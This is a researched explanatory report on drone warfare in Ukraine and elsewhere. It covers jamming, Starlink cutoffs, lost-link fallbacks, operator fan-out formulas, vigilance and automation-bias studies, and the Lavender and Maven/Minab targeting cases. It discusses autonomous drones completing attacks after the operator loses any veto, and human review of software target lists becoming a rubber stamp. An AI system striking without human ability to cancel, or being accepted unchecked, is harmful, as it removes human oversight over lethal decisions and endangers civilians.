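Jamming also disrupts the side that uses it. Watling and Sylvia found that both armies sometimes reduce their jamming to keep their own drone video, and choose frequencies so close to the enemy's that neither can jam the other without losing its own feeds. But the Ukrainian units that Watling studied jam heavily just before and during infantry assaults to keep enemy drones away, although this makes their own drones hard to use. An operator following an assault may therefore lose his feeds just as the soldiers reach the enemy.

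### Fibre-optic control

As it flies, a fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries video and commands. It has no radio link to jam, and the picture doesn't disappear when the drone drops behind trees. The pilot can watch and steer until impact, so he can also turn the drone away until almost the last moment.

The effect of jamming varies by sector. Rob Lee says in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that units near Myrnohrad, in the Pokrovsk area, described jamming so strong that they could fly FPV drones only by fibre-optic cable. Elsewhere, radio still works well enough and allows attacks at longer range.

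The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and restricts how the drone manoeuvres. If it breaks, the operator loses both the video feed and control of the drone. According to Lee, a 50-kilometre spool costs about $2,300 to $2,500, and nearly all spools come from China. A Starlink terminal costs about $500, so some units fit one to their larger FPV drones instead.

### Dependence on Starlink

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, uses more than 11,000 satellites in low orbit. Its delay is low, hills between operator and machine don't block the signal, and it is hard to jam over a wide area. Ukrainian units put it on reconnaissance drones, medium-range attack drones and ground robots, and use it to stream video from their positions to command posts. Lee says that if the war has had a game changer, it is Starlink.

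In 2024 Russia tested jammers that made Starlink unavailable around them, and two of these were destroyed. A jammer gives away its location when it transmits. Bryan Clark suggested to Lee that such a device might reach only about 10 kilometres, which could protect important sites but not a whole front.

A satellite provider can also cut the connection itself. In February 2026, SpaceX disabled Starlink terminals not registered with Ukraine's government, many of them held by Russian forces. Dagens' *Starlink Blackout Throws Russian Units Into Chaos Across the Front* quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that Russian forces in his area were "cut off completely", though the effect varied along the front. Some Ukrainian soldiers with unregistered private terminals also lost service.

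In October, Ukraine had the same problem. Starshield, the military version of Starlink, stopped working on machines moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian corps as saying that the connection dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. A drone at those speeds travels 300 to 670 metres during such a gap. Units cancelled missions, and a presidential adviser said that nobody had warned them.

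Full speed returned on 24 October. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of the commercial service by using it for attacks, but denied responsibility for the limits on Starshield, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). On 12 November, President Zelensky said the cap was back along the entire front. He said Russian jet-powered drones had got through because Ukraine's interceptors could no longer fly fast enough to catch them.

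The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026) reports that SpaceX called Zelensky's claim that limits had returned false and said nothing had changed. Musk had said in October that the American government owns and controls Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decides any limits. President Trump denied making the decision. Whoever was responsible, Ukrainian operators had lost contact with working machines because of a decision made outside their chain of command.

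### What the machine does when the link drops

Someone has to decide in advance how long contact must be broken before the link counts as lost, and what fallback the machine then follows. With dropouts like those in October, a two-second limit would trigger the fallback repeatedly, while a 30-second limit would let the machine continue unsupervised through every dropout.

The simplest response to a lost link is to stop. A ground robot halts and a multi-rotor drone hovers or lands, while a fixed-wing drone can only circle. If the weapon also stops, no attack continues after the operator has lost the ability to cancel it. But the operator can't move the machine out of danger, and the enemy may destroy or capture it. In the village, a robot that stops firing when its link fails could leave the two soldiers without covering fire in front of the door.

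A machine can also return along a stored route or climb until it regains the signal. This ends the attack as well, and the operator often gets control back on the way. Until then, he can't call off the return, even if the soldiers badly need the machine to stay. The machine also has to navigate, which is harder if the enemy is jamming satellite positioning.

It makes sense for a machine to continue to a chosen point when jamming covers only part of the route. The operator can't cancel anything while the machine is out of contact. He regains his veto if the link returns and the machine has to wait at that point for new approval, but not if its orders are to attack whatever is there.

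Finally, the machine can finish an attack on a target that the operator has already selected. The operator marks the target in the picture, and software steers the drone to keep that part of the image in view. Ukrainian crews call this pixel lock. Lee says that most of Ukraine's one-way attack drones now have some form of it for roughly the last kilometre. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 36 seconds. In that time a person can walk about 50 metres, enough to leave a house and reach a vehicle that the drone is about to hit. If the command link has failed but the video link still works, the operator may see this happen and be unable to stop it.

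Losing the link cancels the attack if the machine is programmed to stop or return when this happens. If it is programmed to finish the attack by itself, jamming the link prevents the operator from cancelling.

### Autonomy, or a reason not to launch

Lost links are the main practical argument for giving weapons more autonomy. A strong enough jammer can defeat a remotely controlled drone that has none, and a drone that loses its link near the target may crash somewhere nobody chose. Final-approach software at least steers it toward something a person selected. Soldiers also accept other weapons they can't recall after firing, such as artillery shells.

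Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that the problems of such limited autonomy are mostly about reliability, predictability and mistakes in targeting. They give the example of a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers trained its software on more than 800,000 images. They doubt whether this is enough, since that many images would make less than ten hours of film. The comparison is rough, because well-chosen images can be far more varied than continuous film. Reliability is also only part of the problem, since a drone that never misses its selected target will still hit it after the people there have surrendered.

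The argument for autonomy isn't always convincing, because the software isn't always good enough. A Ukrainian weapons officer told Watling that his pilots would never use pixel lock while they still had video, because it made them much less effective against most targets. Pixel lock did help against air defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas, which have fairly regular outlines, unlike a person half hidden by a wall.

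Critics can accept that jamming is a serious problem and still reject the remedy. A crew that expects to lose contact before impact knows it may be unable to stop the attack, and it can decide not to launch. It may be able to use a fibre-optic link, take a different route, or wait until its own side reduces its jamming. The comparison with artillery is also inconclusive, since a drone crew may choose a risky target because it expects to be able to turn the drone away.

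Refusing to launch can also harm soldiers who needed the attack or people whom an interceptor would have protected. Letting a weapon finish its attack without a link is easiest to justify when nobody is aboard the target, as with an incoming drone, or when a distinctive military vehicle stands far from any house, and hardest when the target is a person whose status can change in seconds. Whether a decision made before the link failed counts as human control is a separate question, but that claim becomes harder to defend the longer the machine continues alone.

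## How much one operator can watch

Even when every link works, an operator can take in only part of what arrives. Pip, the duty officer near Pokrovsk, had 16 to 18 drone broadcasts to watch when he spoke to the American broadcaster NPR in December 2024, in a report republished by Michigan Public. If he looked at 18 pictures in turn for five seconds each, a round would take 90 seconds and each picture would go unwatched for 85 seconds, long enough for someone to walk about 120 metres. More likely he watches whichever picture shows some activity, and the quiet ones go unwatched for longer. The Delta operators whom Andreasen described choose about thirty streams, so a round at the same pace would take them two and a half minutes.

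The person watching usually has other work too. Gusiev, in *Serg Marco*, interviewed Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant in a drone company of Ukraine's 59th Brigade. Karpyuk starts watching the video streams when he wakes up, checks that every crew is on duty and sorts out problems. He and his team also train newcomers and write off lost drones, and he draws up staffing schedules when the weather is bad for flying.

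Pip can follow so many drones because he doesn't fly them. Each drone has a pilot who sees the same picture he does and can call him. Ukraine now wants one person to do the work of several pilots, mainly because it is short of people. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that Lasar's Group, a National Guard drone unit, has had one pilot control all five bombers in a raid.

One operator can also supervise a group of cargo drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes an operator who marks an area on a map, after which software plans the drones' routes and keeps them from colliding. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies each by hand only in the last minutes of its flight. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The drones take off one after another, which probably helps because they then don't all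 need to be flown by hand at once.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines that one operator can handle at once. The usual formula is

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again. If a ground robot can drive itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, the operator can help four others during those 60 seconds, so one person can handle five robots.

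That assumes the operator understands each robot's situation immediately. If it takes 10 seconds to regain awareness after every switch, each intervention lasts 25 seconds and the fan-out falls to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4, or three robots in practice.

The idea comes from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich of Brigham Young University. They started from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up, IT/(IT + NT), which is 15/75, or a fifth, in the first example. Fan-out is one divided by that share. A teleoperated robot has a neglect time close to zero, so it takes all of the operator's attention and the fan-out is one. Olsen and Goodrich also noticed that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because it takes longer to run into trouble. Slowing down would be a poor way to raise fan-out on a road that enemy drones are watching, because the robot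 would be exposed for longer.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) shows how to estimate both times from experiments with a single robot. It points out that neglect time is shorter when the operator sets a higher standard for the robot's performance. It also extends the idea to mixed teams, where each machine must be able to wait while the operator deals with all the others. Suppose an armed robot should never go unwatched for more than 20 seconds. Two supply robots that need 15 seconds each would keep the operator away for 30 seconds, so the armed robot can share its operator with only one of them.

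In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the formula with students who raced for prize money to search a maze with 18 simulated robots. With robots that stopped at the first obstacle, the students kept an average of 1.5 going at once. With robots that could plan a short way ahead, they kept 5.1 going, and 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. In another test, tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the average from 2.5 to 0.9, so the students could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

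Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck. The results were too high, because students stepped in earlier when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In a new experiment, the two most common older models overestimated what people achieved, and the error grew with the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's real ability. That gap may well be larger in war, where operators have good reason to worry about robots that looked reliable in training.

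The formula also assumes that an intervention helps. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites search-and-rescue trials in which experts sometimes improved the robots' performance, for example by directing them to search the ground better, and sometimes worsened it.

### Machines that wait for help

A machine in trouble may have to wait for its operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

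FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If robots in the example wait 20 seconds on average, the fan-out drops from 3.4 to 60/(25 + 20) + 1 = 2.3.

Some of the waiting happens because the operator is busy with another machine, and the rest because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, while waits for a busy operator averaged 35. Including all the waiting lowered their estimate of how many drones one person could handle by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software that assisted the operator.

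The 36 percent came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators using it had the least to do but still missed problems. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in both the easy and the hard sessions.

Calls for help also don't arrive evenly. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) objects that the formula assumes an operator who attends to robots in sequence and never responds to a false alarm. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests with one laboratory robot, that helping ten of them would take between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of a person's time, depending on the task, but adds that these averages don't limit how many robots might need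 help at once. At 30.8 percent, if the robots got into trouble independently, two or more would need help at the same time about 4 percent of the time.

In combat, robots tend to need help at the same time, because a jammer or an artillery barrage can affect every machine in the area within the same minute. If three robots need 25 seconds each, the third waits 50 seconds before the operator looks at it. The two soldiers walking to the house would have reached the door after about 30. An army that bases its number of operators on the average hour will therefore have too few during such attacks, when they are needed most.

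### How attention fails

Much of the work is watching pictures in which nothing happens, and people are bad at doing this for long periods. During the Second World War, British radar operators missed more and more echoes from submarines as their watches went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock test, published in 1948. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour, about 25 percent in the second, and slightly more after that. Psychologists have since found this decline in vigilance in many other monitoring tasks, though its size varies.

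Rare signals are even harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Thunder's staff, who look for litter and fresh earth in fields where hardly anything moves, are closer to the second case. They also can't know in advance what the sign will look like.

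An alert person can also miss something large while searching for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in CT scans and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that twelve of those twenty had looked straight at it. None of the 25 people without medical training who did the same search saw it.

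An operator would have much more reason to notice a white cloth or a child than the radiologists had to notice a gorilla in a lung scan. But the radiologists had a still image, good light and no one talking to them. An operator searching a yard for a rifle could fail to notice the cloth in plain view. A recording of the feed would later show it clearly, and viewers who already knew about it might find the mistake hard to believe.

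Switching between tasks also takes time. In experiments that Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell published in 1995, people who alternated between two simple tasks, such as classifying letters and digits, were a few tenths of a second slower at each switch. Having time to prepare reduced the delay but didn't remove it. Getting reoriented in a mission surely takes longer, but the 10 seconds in the example above is not a measurement. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from the cursor when someone turned to another drone, but not when that person had understood its situation.

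Screens can add to an operator's work. *FleetScape* (2026) describes how operators with separate camera feeds, data panels and maps have to mentally rotate one view to match it with another. In Olsen and Wood's maze, a lower-resolution display that forced students to scroll raised the effort of handling each robot by 25 to 46 percent.

### One person and a hundred robots

Researchers have reported far higher numbers in some trials. OFFSET, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, tested swarms of air and ground robots in mock towns built for army training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. At Fort Campbell in November 2021, two trained "swarm commanders", who couldn't see the real streets, took turns directing the swarm using a virtual-reality model of the town.

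The swarm commander loaded a plan the team had written beforehand and started all or part of it. For other work, the commander chose a ready-made task, such as surveying a building from outside or exploring its interior, and adjusted it. Software could pick suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries arranged their own replacements. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and adapts it to the weather and the other team.

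The commander didn't have to work out who was an enemy, because printed codes on walls and boxes stood for hostile fighters, civilians, bombs and other objects. A robot's camera read the code, and software looked up its meaning in a table. Certain robots could then "neutralise" a hostile fighter with a Bluetooth signal. The exercise included no ambiguous figures, such as someone in a doorway holding a long object.

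Sensors on the commanders' bodies, combined with a model of visual workload, produced 12,181 usable estimates of how hard they were working. Only 3.2 percent counted as overload. According to Adams, overload typically lasted three to five minutes, for example when winds of 29 miles an hour caused trouble for the drones. The commanders told her they never felt unable to continue. These results are good evidence that one person can keep a large swarm working, though Adams and her colleagues had helped build the system and tested only two people. The evidence is weaker for combat, where five minutes of overload are likely to coincide with an attack.

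"One person" also leaves out the rest of the team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by another OFFSET team, lists five roles. The commander followed the situation but didn't direct the swarm. An operator turned the mission plan into tasks for the robots, a "health engineer" monitored the network and the state of individual machines, and a field officer and support staff looked after the equipment on the ground. *GURU* (2026) notes that outside such trials, civil rules still require a pilot to have a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time.

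The swarms in use in Ukraine are much smaller. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes one made by the company Swarmer. A single operator uses a scout drone to find a target, and two bombers then attack it automatically. Swarmer has tested groups of up to 25. With another system, Pasika, drones fly to an area by themselves and circle until the operator gives them targets. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), the head of Ukraine's military AI centre said in May that swarms were still in testing, while the head of a rival company called them "completely overrated". Swarmer's chief executive said people should keep deciding which targets matter.

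If operators must judge each target themselves, a swarm reduces only the time they spend flying the drones. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to examine a target properly. Approving attacks by 25 drones on 25 separate targets would then take more than eight minutes. To keep up, the operator has to spend less time on each target, approve several together, or leave some drones circling.

### Shorter turns, fewer feeds and a second viewer

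Shorter turns at the screen have the clearest measured benefit. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they performed about as well at the end as in their first half-hour. But a command post that copied this would need two people for every screen, and each new viewer would have missed the last half-hour of the feed. They wouldn't know, for example, that a car stopped by the trees had also stopped there earlier, unless the previous viewer mentioned it.

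Giving each operator fewer machines also helps, though operators may not feel the relief right away. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload. Accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight or more from one clip to the next, and improved when the number dropped by as much. Changes of two or four had no clear effect on accuracy. After small reductions, people tended to rate their workload as high as before or higher than when the number had stayed the same.

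The task was artificial, since software could easily report a missing drone. Still, the results suggest that taking two feeds away from an overloaded operator may not help much immediately, and that suddenly giving someone a colleague's eight drones is a bad idea. Karin Larsen, the handler in Nagata's story, gets a fourth squad in this way.

A second viewer can catch some of what the first one misses, but people tend to miss the same difficult things. If each viewer missed one sign in five and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 25. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts, who pooled studies of breast screening in 2008, found that a second reader raised the number of cancers detected by roughly a tenth, which is useful but far less than the simple calculation predicts. The second person also has to look independently, which a viewer in a command post can no longer do after hearing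 the first say "rifle". Patel and Pinciroli (2019), in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, warn that people who share the supervision of robots can become disengaged and lose track of the task.

Alerts need no extra people, but a badly chosen alert can make supervision worse. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software warned operators about busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. In the harder session, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, which waited as long as those of operators who had only a timetable.

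Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, and an alert that identifies a machine currently in trouble would address them. Such an alert is easy to produce when a robot has stopped or its battery is low, because software can measure both. An alert about a person in a doorway requires software that can interpret the image, and the operator then has to judge whether to believe the alert.

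## Software between the feed and the operator

Ukrainian command posts already use software that searches video, draws boxes around objects and labels them, often before anyone has looked at the scene. The operator then has to decide how much to trust the boxes and labels.

### From a picture to a recommendation

The basic component is an object detector, which engineers train on thousands of pictures in which people have marked tanks, trucks or soldiers. The detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in a new picture and gives each box a label and a score between 0 and 1. The operator sees only the boxes that score above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold shows the operator more real targets but also more false alarms. The score reflects how closely an object resembles those in the training pictures, but it is easily mistaken for a probability. In unfamiliar terrain, far fewer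 than nine in ten boxes labelled "truck" with a score of 0.9 may contain a truck.

Ukraine's Avengers detector works inside Vezha, the video part of Delta, and searches drone streams, including those nobody has on screen. Andreasen writes for the Modern War Institute that its alerts flash beside the feed for a person to review. In September 2024 it was detecting 12,000 targets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. By August 2026, a detector trained on Avengers data was analysing more than 100,000 drone streams a month and finding about 70 percent of enemy targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, so if the ministry counts streams the same way in both figures, the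 software searches less than 5 percent of them.

The 70 percent detection rate covers only what is visible in the video, so a gun under a net or a soldier in a cellar doesn't count as a miss. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, and without one the detection rate is little help in judging how far an operator should trust an alert.

After detection, software can merge a drone picture, a radio intercept and an older sighting into one record, so people don't count the same vehicle three times. Merging can also make weak evidence look strong, for example when two of the three reports repeat the first. Other programs rank the results by type, distance or value, and some recommend which target to attack and with which weapon. A ranking affects decisions even when nobody follows it blindly, because an operator with ten minutes may not reach the bottom of the list. Once someone has chosen a target,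 pixel lock can take over the final approach.

The Hornet, an attack drone that costs less than $5,000, combines several of these functions. Rob Lee said on ChinaTalk in May 2026 that the pilot enters a kind of target and the software draws boxes around candidates as the drone flies. He said the software produces false positives but does find things for the pilot.

Other accounts suggest that the drone can do more by itself. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto targets as they find them. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that figure for the three months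 to September and describes a system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. The accounts are compatible if Lee was describing how crews with a good link usually fly the drone and the others were describing what it can do without one. If the software draws a box around something that isn't a target, a pilot who is watching only has to look again, but with no pilot watching, the drone may attack it.

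The software makes some mistakes that a person rarely would. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, told CEPA that trees can confuse it and that it sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to double-check its target locks. But CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that software can also pick out decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, and can recognise targets at about a kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres.

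### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose a unit's video contains 10,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets. The software flags 90 percent of the targets, or 45, and misses the other five. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the 9,950 other objects, or 199. The operator receives 244 alerts, of which only 18 percent are correct. At 20 seconds each, checking them takes 81 minutes.

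The share of alerts that are right is

ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of objects that are targets, s the share of targets that the software finds, and f the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. When p is very small, almost everything in view is a chance for a false alarm. Statisticians call p the base rate, and people who judge an alert by the detector's accuracy alone tend to forget it.

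The table compares the example with two invented alternatives. In the first, the unit raises the threshold, so the software finds 70 percent of targets and wrongly flags 0.3 percent of everything else. In the second, the software is unchanged but ten times as many targets are in view.

| Case | Targets found | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 45 of 50 | 199 | 18% | 81 min |
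| Higher threshold | 35 of 50 | 30 | 54% | 22 min |
| More targets in view | 450 of 500 | 190 | 70% | 213 min |

Raising the threshold saves an hour of checking but leaves 15 targets unflagged instead of five. The better threshold depends on what the unit is doing. Someone looking for a gun that is shelling his own infantry may accept many false alarms, but someone choosing houses to bomb should not.

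The last row shows that the same software's labels can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Along a tree line that only soldiers use, most boxes labelled "soldier" will be right. In a village where a few dozen residents remain, most boxes with that label may contain residents. A crew that learned to trust the software at the tree line will bring that trust to the village.

Human checking removes many false alerts, but not all. If the operator correctly judges 95 percent of the alerts in the original example, he approves about 43 real targets and 10 false ones, so nearly one approval in five is wrong. Watching for longer doesn't necessarily make the software more accurate. At 30 frames a second, it processes 300 images of a puddle in ten seconds, but if the glint resembles a vehicle in the first frame, it probably will in most of the others.

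### What people do with the machine's answer

The calculation assumes that the operator judges each alert on its merits. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine did not flag (an error of omission).

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that worked perfectly, and some also had a computer that announced events they had to respond to. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed about 41 percent of those events, while students without it missed about 3 percent of the same events.

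The largest experiment on military decisions is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. People had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more.

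Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet judged ten aircraft after five practice rounds. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians.

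The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when they read that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. It is sensible to give more weight to a tested adviser, although in the experiment the testing label had no connection with whether the advice was right.

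Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's training may explain the result, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Skill at the task is another possible explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent right. The civilians got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had more reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

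The experiment also measured the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion). The published rate is about 45 percent of trials in both groups. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to count everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was right, including people whose first answer already agreed with it.

Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as wrongly accepting it. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement.

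Other experiments have found much more deference than the cadets showed. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed people a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had them classify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. An AI then gave advice, which was in fact random. When the advice contradicted their decision, people reversed it 58 percent of the time in the first study and 67 percent in the second. Unlike the cadets, they had nothing to check the advice against, because they could not look at the picture again.

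Professional experience helps people catch wrong suggestions, but may not be enough when checking is difficult. In a 2023 study in the journal Radiology, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The most experienced radiologists graded 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

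An operator's task is usually closer to the radiologist's than to the cadet's. If software puts a box labelled "rifle" over a line less than a pixel thick, he can't confirm the label from the same picture. The better the software, the more tempted he may be to accept the label even when it is wrong. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. When nearly all alerts are right, an operator may stop looking and accept the rare false one. Mostly false alerts create the opposite risk, because he learns to dismiss them and may dismiss a real one.

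### When people and software do better together

Software can help a great deal when people use it to decide where to direct their attention. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where cancers are about as rare as the targets in the calculation. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues published in The Lancet Oncology the first results of a Swedish trial with 80,033 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software scored the scans first, then one radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, with the suspicious areas marked. Screening with the software found 6.1 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.1 in the control group. The rate of false positives was about the same, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do.

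Vezha uses software in a similar way, because most of its streams show nothing of interest for hours. But the radiologists had good images and no enemy trying to deceive them. They could also check their readings against biopsies later, while a strike crew may never learn who was in the house it hit.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help when people were the better judges, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse, presumably because they often overruled it at the wrong moments.

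CSIS reports that in Ukraine, autonomous navigation during final guidance makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed, mostly because the attack no longer depends on a good link and a skilled pilot. But experienced pilots who still have video tend to do better by hand, partly because they can tell when the software has locked onto the wrong feature, as Andreasen notes.

### Lavender

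The best-known allegation that human checking became a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored most of Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and, at its peak, marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said that in the first weeks of the war the army let them treat this list almost like an order, and that their main check was whether the target was a man. One officer said he added nothing except a stamp of approval and spent about 20 seconds on each target.

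The army had reportedly approved this use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. If that held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That is fewer than two in a thousand of a population of about 2.3 million, a far lower error rate than the 2 percent in the calculation above. Checking the person's sex would catch few of those errors, since most of those wrongly marked were presumably men too.

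The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement that The Guardian published the same day. The military said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the rules.

Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. By contrast, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) concludes that four digital tools Israel has used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and it calls for a moratorium on basing targeting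 decisions on AI.

The accounts differ partly because the military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did under pressure. A rule that requires an independent examination doesn't show that one took place. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a name would help settle the matter, but the military has not released them. Even if every review had lasted an hour, commanders would still have had to decide how many wrong names they could accept.

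### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. American press accounts report that at least 123 children died.

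The fullest account of how the school became a target is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials, some directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the compound. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

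At least one American analyst noticed the changes and logged them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database that supplies targets. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school.

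The old entry then went into the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, merges more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff select and process targets. Human Rights Watch notes that Maven reportedly worked with Claude, a language model from Anthropic, during the campaign. Maven cut much of the work of listing proposed targets and comparing them with an operation's aims from hours to several minutes. The site was one of the targets recommended for the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half.

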